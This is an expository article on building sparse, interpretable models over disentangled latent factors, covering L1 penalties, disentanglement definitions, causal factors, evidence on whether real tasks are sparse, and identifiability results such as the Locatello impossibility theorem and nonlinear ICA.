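# Building sparse, interpretable models from disentangled latent factors

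## What it means for a model to be sparse in its latent factors

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that helps generate the observed data, such as the colour of an object in a photograph, its position, or the direction of the light. A camera records only pixels, so the factors have to be inferred from them. A model is sparse in its latent factors when each of its outputs depends on only a few of them. Researchers study such models mainly because a person could follow how the model reaches a prediction. Many also expect them to learn new tasks from fewer examples and to perform better when conditions change. The idea combines two older lines of work, sparse statistical models and representation learning. Representations are the re-descriptions of raw data that a neural network computes on the way to its output.

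### A linear model that a reader can check

Suppose a hospital records a hundred named measurements for each patient and fits a linear model to predict the risk of a stroke:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

Suppose also that the fitting leaves only three nonzero weights, so the model is −5 + 0.04 × age + 0.9 × past strokes + 0.7 × heart failure, with heart failure entered as 1 or 0. A patient of 70 with one past stroke and no heart failure scores −1.3. A doctor can redo that sum on paper and, if a clerk entered the stroke by mistake, correct the score to −2.2. Errors in the other 97 measurements would not change the score.

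Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, defend sparsity on largely these grounds. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and a short model makes it easier to catch typing errors and to ask what would happen if one input changed. Their cautionary example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 variables, typing errors in those variables have influenced outcomes, and it does not seem to be more accurate than a very small decision tree.

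The set of nonzero weights is the model's support, and its size is commonly measured in two ways. L0, written ‖w‖₀, counts the nonzero entries, so it is 3 for the hospital model. L1, written ‖w‖₁, adds up the absolute values of the entries. Readers care about L0, but it is awkward to train with because the count stays the same as a weight changes, then jumps when the weight reaches zero. A method that improves a model by small steps therefore can't use the count to choose its next step. Trying every set of three inputs out of a hundred instead would mean fitting 161,700 models.

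The L1 penalty has a slope and still produces exact zeros. Suppose a single weight w would have the best value a without any penalty, and we choose w to minimise ½(w − a)² + λ|w|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Then w is 0 whenever a lies between −λ and λ, and otherwise it is a moved towards zero by λ. A squared penalty, ½λw², would give a/(1 + λ), which is smaller than a but not zero unless a is. Statisticians call linear regression with an L1 penalty the lasso. Its drawback is that it also shrinks the weights it keeps, which a penalty on only the number of nonzero weights would not do.

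Rudin and colleagues note that sparser models are not always more interpretable, and that people distrust accounts of complicated matters that look too simple. The hospital model is readable both because it has few inputs and because each input means something to a doctor.

### Why the recipe fails on pixels and words

Images and text fail both conditions. Rudin and colleagues contrast tables, where each column is meaningful, with raw data, where a single pixel or word is not useful alone. They ask whether anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. Such a classifier would usually perform poorly too. If a dog moves a little to the left, the photograph still shows a dog, but the pixel that showed its ear now shows grass, so no fixed weight on that pixel can be right for both pictures. Words are somewhat more useful because they have meanings, but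 a weight on "not" is of little use unless the model also accounts for what follows it.

*Sparsity and interpretability*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes pruning a network that classifies MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Pruning means deleting weights and retraining those that remain. It cut the network from 26,432 weights to 539, and accuracy fell from above 95% to 90.5%. Drawn as a graph of its arithmetic, the pruned network still had 963 nodes and 1,173 connections, and the post concludes that it was hard to extract any insight from it. In a second version, only the layers after the first were pruned, and the first layer's weights were displayed as small pictures. This network was easier to read, with 93.5% accuracy, but it kept 95% of its weights.

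MNIST is also an easy case because every digit is centred in its frame. One reader of the post worked out that the network distinguishes a 7 from a 1 by responding to ink near the bottom edge. The digits were centred by their centre of mass, and since a 7 is top-heavy, its foot reaches lower than that of a 1. This rule is accurate and uses few pixels, but it depends more on how the images were centred than on the shapes of the digits.

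Later studies disagree on whether sparse weights make a model easier to understand. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned a vision transformer, a common kind of image network, and compared it with dense models at several levels, from single neurons to the small groups of nodes behind each class. The weights became more modular, but nothing else became simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that language models with sparse weights contain small circuits whose parts often match natural concepts. However, sparser weights reduce capability, and the method has not kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Designers can also seek sparsity in other parts of a model, and the proposal that concerns latent factors starts by changing the inputs.

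### The factors and the function that mixes them

The usual starting point is a story about where data come from. In the version that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, set out, nature first draws a short list of factors z from some distribution, and then draws an observation x that depends on z. If the second step involves no chance, it reduces to

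x = g(z)

where g is the mixing function. Think of a program that draws a coloured block on a table from four numbers: horizontal position, vertical position, hue and brightness of the lamp. The program is g. At 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, its output x has 12,288 entries.

To tell whether the block is in the left half of the picture, a model needs only one of the four numbers in z. If it used x instead, it would need a rule over thousands of entries, because no single entry is enough to decide. The model is therefore sparse in z but dense in x, which is the reason for looking for z.

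An encoder is a learned map f from the observation x to a representation, and a decoder is a learned map from the representation back to an observation. Together they form an autoencoder, which is trained so that the decoder's output resembles x. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, points out that an autoencoder needs some restriction, because otherwise it can learn to copy its input. A narrow representation is one such restriction.

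The variational autoencoder, or VAE, uses a probabilistic one. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate of the code. Training draws a random code from those bell curves, passes it to the decoder, and minimises

reconstruction error + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

with the sum running over the coordinates. The second term measures how far each bell curve lies from a fixed standard one, the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. A coordinate that ignores the image can match the prior exactly and adds nothing to the loss. A coordinate that carries information has to depart from it, so training keeps it in use only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds. After training, people usually take the means as the representation.

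That loss has no term for hue or position. Many codes can reconstruct the images equally well and look equally simple, and Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can identify the right one from unlabelled data without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

### When a representation is disentangled

The loose idea is that a change in one factor should change one coordinate of the representation. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, use a precise version. Let f_true be the map from an observation to its true factors. A learned encoder is disentangled when, for every x,

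f_learned(x) = D P f_true(x)

Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the factors, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal, which rescales them. If the true factors are (position, hue), then (3 × hue, −position) is a disentangled representation. The order, scale and one sign have changed, but each coordinate still depends on only one factor.

The representation (position + hue, position − hue) is entangled, but it loses no information. Half the sum of its two coordinates gives the position, and half their difference gives the hue. It is linearly equivalent to the true factors, meaning that f_learned(x) = L f_true(x) for some invertible matrix L. Disentanglement is the special case L = DP.

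An ordinary linear predictor can be equally accurate on a disentangled or an entangled representation. If the true rule applies weights W to the true factors, and the learned representation is those factors multiplied by an invertible matrix L, then a predictor with weights W L⁻¹ gives exactly the same outputs. But an entangled representation usually requires more nonzero weights. With two factors, answering a question about position alone takes one weight in the disentangled representation and two in the entangled one. With a hundred factors and a typical L, a one-factor question takes about a hundred weights in the entangled representation. Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that if training limits the number of nonzero weights, a predictor on a disentangled representation can still express the true rule, while one on an entangled representation may not be able to. A sparsity penalty on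 an entangled representation can therefore reduce accuracy without making the model easier to understand.

Some researchers use a weaker definition, which allows any invertible change of each coordinate, such as reporting the logarithm of a size instead of the size. Such a change doesn't alter the support of a question, but it may make a linear rule nonlinear, so the predictor may need a curve for each coordinate instead of a single weight.

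### Factors that vary and factors that cause

The word "factor" can mean a generative factor or a causal factor. A generative factor varies in the data and helps determine the observation. A causal factor is one that somebody could set to a chosen value, changing whatever depends on it. The lamp in the block program is both. But factors in the world also affect each other, and then the two meanings call for different models.

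In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write each causal variable as Sᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Sᵢ, Uᵢ), where the parents are its direct causes and Uᵢ is independent noise. An intervention replaces one of these equations, for example with a constant, and leaves the others unchanged. In one of their examples, altitude and temperature vary together across weather stations, so a statistical model could predict either from the other. But altitude affects temperature, not the other way around. The rule that predicts temperature from altitude should therefore carry over from Austria to Switzerland, while the rule that predicts altitude from temperature changes with the mix of mountains and valleys.

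Much of the work on disentanglement has assumed that the factors are statistically independent, which in this scheme means that no factor has parents. This assumption is convenient but often false. Forks and knives often appear together, as do beds and lamps, yet a useful representation should have a separate factor for each. Rudin and colleagues suggest that such dependence is one reason generative models that separated age, pose and identity in pictures of faces failed to break whole scenes into objects.

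### Where the proposal came from

In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) listed general assumptions about the world that a learning method might exploit, including that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any given observation and that different tasks share factors. One way to simplify a representation is to make it insensitive to whatever the task does not need, but a network's features may have to serve many tasks, each with its own relevant subset of factors, and nobody knows those subsets in advance. They therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as possible, so that each task can use the few factors it needs.

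According to Bengio's paper of the following year, a simple transformation should recover each factor from a successfully disentangled representation, ideally using only a few of its elements. The paper also cited an artificial image task as a reason to pursue such representations. Every black-box learner that Gulcehre and Bengio tried had failed at the task, but a network could learn it when given fully disentangled inputs. Pre-training on the raw images did not disentangle them enough to help.

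Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, applied sparsity to thoughts rather than tasks. A system would keep a large representation of its situation, and an attention mechanism would select a few elements from it at a time. Training would favour representations in which a few elements are enough to make a true or useful statement. For example, a few abstract variables may predict whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table, even when nobody could predict the resulting pixels. Sentences also involve only a few concepts each, so Bengio expected the elements to correspond to words and the system's explanations to become easier to put into language. The paper had no experiments and left open how to train the attention mechanism, which could learn to select facts that are easy to predict but useless. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) restated the idea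 as a sparse factor graph, in which the joint distribution of the high-level variables is a product of terms that each involve only a few of them.

Schölkopf and colleagues also proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They factor the distribution of the causal variables into one term for each variable given its direct causes, and they expect a small change in the world to alter only a few of those terms. In their example, a finger moves and a cube falls. This is easy to describe in terms of positions, but it changes a great many pixels, and a change of lighting can alter every pixel. They present the hypothesis as a tendency that may not hold for every change.

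### The proposal as three claims

Together, these papers propose building models on latent factors and letting each output use only a few of them. That amounts to three claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

1. Few factors matter for each question. For a given task there is a small support, and the answer depends on z only through the factors in it. This is a claim about the world, and it does not depend on any network. Where the factors are known, a researcher can test it by allowing a predictor one factor, then two, then three, and watching where the accuracy stops rising. It is easy to believe for "is this person wearing glasses?" and much less so for "is this a good photograph?"

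2. The factors can be recovered. The data, along with assumptions that somebody has stated, must determine the factors up to the harmless D and P. Recent theory gives conditions for this. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks that learn to classify, and prove that with enough units the part of the representation that affects the labels is a linear function of the true factors. To get from there to one unit per factor they need more, such as non-negative factors and activations together with a preference for small activations.

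3. Training can make a network use only those factors. A good representation does not ensure this, because a complicated predictor on top of it can still combine everything with everything. Rudin and colleagues observe that in most disentangled networks the step from concepts to output remains a black box.

*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) shows the kind of result the proposal is meant to produce. It gives each task, such as "wearing a hat" or "wearing a tie", a mask that selects which latent coordinates of an image generator the task may change, and uses an L1 penalty to keep the selection small. The selected coordinates changed the intended attribute, but without the penalty they also changed unrelated factors such as colour. The comparison relies on visual inspection because nobody has a list of the true factors behind a real photograph.

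## Choosing what should be sparse

A sparse model has many zeros, but researchers put them in different places and often use the word "sparse" for every case. Their placement determines what a person can check in the finished model. Six choices are common.

- Few inputs used, as in the stroke model. A reader can redo the sum by hand.
- Few latents active for each input. A photograph of a kitchen might activate units for "table", "fork" and "window" and leave thousands of others at zero. Sparse dictionary learning rebuilds each input in this way, as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and sparse autoencoders do the same for the activations inside a trained network. A reader can list the units that were active for one input and look at other inputs that activate them.
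- Few factors used for each task. A predictor of whether the block is in the left half of the picture can give the hue a weight of zero. A reader can look up the support, then change the hue and see whether the answer changes.
- Few factors behind each observed feature. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, give the example of film ratings, where each film belongs to only a few genres. Their decoder has a list of weights for every film, one per factor, and a zero cuts that factor off from that film. A reader can look up the films with the largest weights on a factor. For one factor these were *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*. The method needs columns with a fixed meaning, so it suits ratings, word counts and gene activity but not pixels.
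- Few links between factors. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, use a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, in which an agent takes actions. If the actions move only the robot, and only the robot can push the ball, a graph of what influences what has few arrows. A reader can check them one at a time, for example by asking whether any action ever moves the tree. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* compares such sparse operations to instructions in assembly language, which generally take no more than two or three arguments.
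- Few nonzero weights. In the sparsest models of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and a reader can trace how a model closes a quotation mark through 12 nodes and 9 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one by one, against almost none in dense models.

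### Which kinds imply which

Sparse weights give sparse connections between neurons almost by definition. The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says this implies sparse connections between features only if we count the neurons and residual channels as the features. (Residual channels are the shared lines through which a transformer's layers pass information.) If the meaningful features are instead combinations of many neurons, the connections between them may still be dense.

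A model with sparse activations can still have dense connections. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 1,000 latents each, and each input activates three latents per layer. At most nine links between active latents matter for any one input, but different inputs activate different latents, so all one million links may be used over a large dataset. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats sparse links as a separate goal. It trains one sparse autoencoder on the input of a network block and another on the output, keeping only the k largest latents in each. It also penalises the Jacobian, a table of slopes that records how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. Keeping k latents active limits this table to k² nonzero entries for each input, and the penalty pushes many of those towards zero.

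Sparse weights do not ensure that an output depends on few inputs. For example, a network could add up 1,024 numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on for ten layers. Each neuron takes two inputs, and the network has 2,046 nonzero weights, where a fully connected network of the same shape would have 699,050. The output still depends on all 1,024 numbers. Sparse weights also do not force activations to be zero, although *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that activations in the residual channels became sparser as the weights did.

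A sparse code is also different from a sparse task. Every picture of the block has a position, a hue and a lamp brightness, so none of these factors is ever absent. But answering a question about the picture may require only one of them. For this reason, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues combine a dense representation with sparse predictors. They contrast this approach with supervised dictionary learning, where the code is sparse but the classifier that uses it may be complicated.

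An experiment by Moran and colleagues suggests that a method can recover the true factors less well if it favours the wrong kind of sparsity. They made synthetic data from two factors that were almost never zero. Six of the seven observed features depended on one factor each, and the seventh depended on both. Variational sparse coding, which favours factors with many zeros, recovered the true factors less well than an ordinary VAE. Moran and colleagues think this is probably because only the map from factors to features was sparse. Their own method, which favours zeros in that map, did better than both.

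### Why the factors have to be separated first

The proposal to build on latent factors mostly concerns the factors used for each task, and that kind of sparsity depends on the coordinates. Take two factors and a task whose answer is y = 3z₁. Now suppose that an encoder has learned the same two factors turned by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Adding the two equations gives z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so the formula for y becomes y = 2.12u₁ + 2.12u₂, with the weights rounded. If z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 1, both formulas give 6. The sizes of the weights compare as follows.

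| Representation | Weights | L0 | L1 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (z₁, z₂) | 3 and 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| (u₁, u₂) | 2.12 and 2.12 | 2 | 4.24 | 9 |

Limiting the predictor to one nonzero weight does no harm in the original coordinates, but in the rotated coordinates it means dropping u₁ or u₂. If the two factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best remaining predictor then explains only half of the variance in y. The squared weights have the same sum in both rows, so a squared penalty does not favor either representation.

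The problem grows with the number of factors. With twenty factors and a generic mixing matrix L, the answer 3z₁ requires twenty nonzero weights, because a weight would be zero only by coincidence. If L is a random rotation, the L1 norm typically rises from 3 to about 11. Someone reading the twenty small weights could not tell that the task depends on a single factor.

Weights W on the true factors become W L⁻¹ on the mixed ones. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues prove that a linear predictor fitted to the mixed factors with unlimited data has these weights. They also prove that, with limited data, predictors fitted to the true and mixed factors give identical predictions on every input if each representation has a unique best fit and nothing penalises the weights, because the same set of functions is available in both cases. Comparing the accuracy of two such predictors therefore can't show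 which representation is disentangled.

A limit on the number of factors used breaks this tie. It reduces variance, the error that comes from fitting the accidents of a small sample, for both representations because it leaves fewer functions to choose from. But it can add bias, the error that remains even with unlimited data because the permitted functions don't include the right one. This happens only with the entangled representation, where W L⁻¹ may use more factors than the limit allows. The limit can still improve the entangled predictor if it reduces variance more than it adds bias.

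Not all mixing harms a given task. Suppose L mixes z₂ with z₃ and leaves the other factors alone. A question about z₁ still needs one weight, and a question that uses both z₂ and z₃ still needs two. The mixing adds weights only when a question uses one of the pair without the other. A single sparse task is therefore weak evidence that the whole representation is disentangled. The theorem in which Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues derive disentanglement from sparse tasks requires many tasks with different supports.

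### How much data the right coordinates save

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) had already explained why some learning methods can use such coordinates and others can't. A method is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs together leaves its predictions unchanged. Examples include logistic regression with a squared penalty and neural networks trained by backpropagation from random initial weights with no preferred direction.

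Ng proved that any rotationally invariant learning method, such as logistic regression with a squared (L2) penalty, can need a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the label depends only on whether one input exceeds a threshold. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 version still had a very low error with 1,000 inputs, while the L2 version's error quickly approached chance level (0.5) as inputs were added.

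Putting an ordinary network on top of disentangled factors may waste the disentanglement. If the network is rotationally invariant, it will learn equally well from a rotated copy of the factors. To make use of the disentanglement, training has to favour the given coordinates, which an L1 penalty does.

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues tested the combination in a simulation. They drew 100 factors from a bell-shaped distribution in which neighbouring factors had a correlation of 0.9. The value to predict was a weighted sum of some of the factors plus a little noise, and the share of factors with a nonzero weight ranged from 5% to 80%. The disentangled representation was the list of true factors. They made the entangled one by multiplying that list by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the factors without stretching them, so that neither version was numerically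 harder to fit. On each representation they trained a lasso, which has an L1 penalty, and a ridge regression, which has a squared penalty, and chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation. They trained on between 25 and 150 examples and tested on 1,000 others.

When the task used 5% of the factors and there were 25 examples, the lasso on the true factors explained more than half of the variation in the answers (an R² above 0.5), while the other three combinations had an R² near zero. The lasso reached the best attainable score with 50 examples on the true factors and 150 on the mixed factors. At the smallest sample sizes, the lasso on the mixed factors was the worst of the four. Ridge regression did equally well on both representations, as expected from the unchanged sum of squares. The lasso's advantage on the true factors shrank as the task used more of them, and with enough examples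 all four combinations performed similarly.

So the gain required disentangled factors, a sparsity penalty, a sparse task and little data. The simulation also favoured the idea, because the true rule was linear and the disentangled representation was exact. An encoder trained on images would recover the factors with some error, and the simulation doesn't measure how much error would remove the gain.

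### When the task needs many factors

Evidence from economics gives a reason to doubt that real tasks are usually sparse. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) used a linear model that could be either sparse or dense. Each predictor entered the model with probability q, and the weights of those that entered could be shrunk by varying amounts. They estimated both q and the amount of shrinkage from the data. They fitted the model to six well-known datasets on subjects such as American industrial production, economic growth across countries, stock returns and murder rates.

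Only the murder-rate data clearly favoured a small q. The data on economic growth and on court rulings about government takings of property favoured using all the predictors. For industrial production, the best q was about 0.23, or 30 of the 130 predictors, but the data did not determine which 30. A list from a single fit would have looked like a discovery about the economy, even though other lists fitted about as well.

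Giannone and colleagues also ran the lasso on artificial data with 100 predictors. When all 100 affected the outcome, the lasso still set many of the small weights to zero, which made the data look much sparser than they were. A short list of factors from an L1 penalty is therefore not evidence that the task needs only a few. A better test is whether a denser model with shrunken weights predicts new data more accurately. Their denser model did so against sparse models on the six datasets.

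Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, re-examined an earlier version of the work and found that the apparent sparsity depended on the distribution assumed for the nonzero weights. The amount of sparsity in these datasets is therefore still disputed. Their objection does not undermine the artificial-data evidence against the lasso's short lists, though, because the correct number of predictors in that data was known.

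The six datasets also concern measured variables, and a rule can be dense in those but sparse in latent factors. Giannone and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends only on the main common trend in the predictors, which takes one number to describe if the trend is a coordinate and otherwise requires every predictor. This supports the search for latent factors, but it also makes sparsity easy to claim dishonestly. If y is the sum of twenty factors, a researcher can define that sum as a new factor and say that y depends on only one. As Giannone and colleagues point out, such coordinates always exist after the fact, so asking whether a rule is sparse is meaningful only for coordinates chosen without looking at the outcome. A natural safeguard is to require the same latent factors to serve many tasks, since a coordinate made for one task will usually be of little use for the next.

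If a task needs most of the factors, an L1 penalty adds bias even when the representation is perfectly disentangled. A model fitted with a squared penalty may then predict better. Its factors would still have names, but the reader would have to weigh dozens of small contributions, and most of the benefit of a short model would be lost.

### When the reader thinks in other concepts

A task may be sparse in the factors that generated the data and still be hard to follow, because people don't necessarily think in those factors. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish the generating factors from the concepts a particular observer uses. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know little about them and go by its redness. A colour-blind observer may not distinguish wavelengths of light that helped to produce the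 image. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) similarly criticises researchers in causal representation learning for often assuming that the causes of the data will be meaningful to people.

The mismatch changes the number of nonzero weights. If ripeness depends on five chemical quantities, a rule with one weight on the shopper's concept of ripeness needs five weights on the chemist's factors. *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) adds that the useful combination of factors can change with the task. For example, one task may need a concept that combines an object's shape and vertical position, even though an image generator sets them separately. The paper proposes learning the generating factors first, then building concepts from them for each task. This keeps the factors reusable, but a reader also has to understand how the concepts are built from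 them.

Disentanglement may not be enough even when a concept and a factor coincide. Marconato and colleagues note that, under a loose definition, a coordinate could depend on brightness alone and still scramble its values. As a lamp got brighter, for example, the coordinate could go from 0.9 to 0.1 and then to 0.6. They therefore also require that, on average, the coordinate steadily rise or steadily fall as the concept increases. The stricter definition, which permits only reordering and rescaling, already meets this condition.

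One response is to make the reader's concepts the target from the start. This is consistent with the argument of Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, whose "true" encoder depends partly on what the model's builder considers interpretable and need not retain everything in the image. But someone then has to decide whose concepts to use. Marconato and colleagues note that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and meaningless to the patient, so a diagnosis that is sparse in the doctor's vocabulary may have no short version in the patient's.

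## Checking whether the factors can be recovered, and how recovery is scored

A sparse rule over latent factors is of little use if the factors can't be recovered. Before training an encoder, a builder can check whether the factors are identifiable, meaning that the data would determine them given unlimited observations and perfect training. Formally, a model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always give different distributions of observations.

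*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, unlimited tosses determine it. But suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives 69% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses could show which pair the computer used.

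Latent factors are never identifiable in this strict sense, because reordering them or changing their units leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Researchers therefore accept the ambiguities that their definition of disentanglement allows. Any further ambiguity comes from the model and its assumptions, so a larger network or a better training method won't remove it.

### Gaussian factors can be rotated unnoticed

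Suppose two factors are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, or Gaussian. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the origin. A rotation does not change that distance. So if we turn the factors by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, the new coordinates u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

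The images could have been generated by drawing z and rendering g(z), or by drawing u, rotating it back by 45 degrees and then rendering the result. Both processes produce every image with the same probability, so the images give no reason to prefer z to u. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that ordinary VAEs have the same problem because their prior is this same Gaussian.

### Linear mixing of other factors can be undone

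If the factors are not Gaussian and the mixing function is a matrix, this problem does not arise. Two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. At the diamond's right-hand corner the second coordinate must be close to zero, while in the middle it can vary widely, so the rotated coordinates are not independent. Anyone who knows that the true factors are independent can therefore rule out the rotated coordinates.

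A short calculation shows that this works for every distribution except the Gaussian, provided the densities are smooth. We can first rescale the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation (and perhaps a reflection) to find. Let L₁ and L₂ be the logarithms of the two factors' densities, and turn the factors by an angle θ. If the turned coordinates were independent too, their log density would be a function of one plus a function of the other, and its mixed second derivative would be zero. Up to a sign, working out that derivative gives

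sin θ cos θ · (L₁″(z₁) − L₂″(z₂)) = 0

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the factors and flips signs, or L₁″ and L₂″ equal the same constant everywhere. A density whose log has a constant second derivative is Gaussian. So if at most one factor is Gaussian, independence determines the factors up to order and scale.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact to find the factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the intuition that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves are, so ICA searches for the combinations of the observed signals that look least like a bell curve.

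### Nonlinear mixing and the impossibility theorem

A camera mixes position and hue nonlinearly. A nonlinear transformation can bend the diamond back into a square, which removes the evidence that the coordinates are wrong.

Let position and hue be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and apply three steps to them.

1. Replace each factor by the Gaussian value at the same percentile. For example, 0.84 is the 84th percentile, which on a standard bell curve is about 0.99.
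2. Turn the resulting pair by 45 degrees.
3. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which is again a number between 0 and 1.

The table follows two images that have the same position but different hues.

| (position, hue) | As Gaussians | After the rotation | As percentiles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.99, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.99, 0.99) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

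Changing only the hue moved both new coordinates, but they are still independent and uniform. The first and third steps act on each coordinate separately, so they cannot create dependence, and the second step does not change the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians.

Together, the three steps form a map h. A renderer that takes the new coordinates, applies the inverse of h and then draws the picture with g produces the same images with the same probabilities as the original renderer. An encoder that outputs position and hue is disentangled if the first account is true and entangled if the second is. No training method that uses only images can determine which account is true.

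Locatello and colleagues proved the general version as Theorem 1 of their 2019 paper. If z consists of two or more independent factors and has a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions h such that h(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of h(z) depends on every factor (∂hᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j). The proof follows the three steps above, but replaces the 45-degree rotation with a length-preserving matrix that has no zero entries. For three factors, one such matrix has 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else.

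Earlier work on ICA had similar results. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function, and how to construct families of them. Later papers usually cite the 1999 journal version. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying construction to work by Georges Darmois in 1952. Suppose, for example, that we record people's heights and weights, and replace each weight by its percentile among people of the same height. At every height these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile now look like two independent factors behind the data. But we could have started from weight instead, or from the sum of the two, and found a different pair. Theorem 1 adds a solution in which every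 coordinate mixes every factor.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that no method using only unlabelled observations can work for every generative model with independent, continuous factors, however much data it has. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the right answer as the amount of data grows.

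But the theorem does not show that the entangled alternative is a plausible account of any real dataset. To draw a block from the warped coordinates, the second renderer has to undo the warp first. If training favoured simpler renderers, it might recover position and hue anyway. The commentary makes this point, since the theorem takes no account of the structure that real generative processes may have. For training to succeed in this way, the learning method must favour some solutions over others, and those solutions must be the ones that match the world. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to investigate whether ordinary methods have such a preference.

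The theorem also assumes that the learner sees only the observations, so it does not apply when the learner also has labels, time stamps or pairs of related images. Dropping the assumption that the factors are independent does not by itself make the model identifiable. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that a model with an unrestricted decoder stays unidentifiable whatever distribution it assigns to the factors, unless that distribution depends on something else the learner observes.

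### Observing something besides the image

Khemakhem and colleagues therefore assume that each observation comes with an auxiliary variable, such as a class label or the time of recording, and that the factors are independent once its value is known. The entangled coordinates then have to pass the independence test at every value of that variable.

Suppose we record two independent Gaussian factors in the morning and again in the evening. Both have variance 1 in the morning. In the evening the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. If we rotate the factors by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are independent in the morning but have a correlation of 0.6 in the evening, so we can rule out the rotation. If only the averages differ between morning and evening, the rotated coordinates are independent at both times, and we can't rule it out. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that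 this ambiguity also remains in their general setting.

With a nonlinear mixing function, the argument needs one more step. The log density of an image is a sum of terms for the factors plus a term for how much the mixing function stretches space at that point. The stretching is the same in the morning and in the evening, so subtracting one log density from the other removes it. The difference is a weighted sum of simple functions of the individual factors, such as their squares if only the variances change. Any two models that fit the data must give the same sum. With enough different recordings, these equalities form a system of linear equations, and solving it shows that the simple functions in one model are a linear mixture of those in the other. The remaining ambiguity is a matrix rather than an arbitrary nonlinear function, and further conditions reduce the matrix to a reordering.

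The method can lose more than the order and scale of the factors. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, it recovers only the square of each factor in the simplest models. If position is measured from the middle of the picture, a learned square would not distinguish left from right.

The theorem also requires nk + 1 suitably different values of the auxiliary variable, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of changing quantities in each. Ten factors with changing means and variances therefore need 21 values. In a test on synthetic data built to meet the theorem's assumptions, Khemakhem and colleagues mixed five sources with a neural network and used 40 time segments. Their identifiable VAE, which receives the segment label, reached a mean correlation above 0.95 with the true sources, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them.

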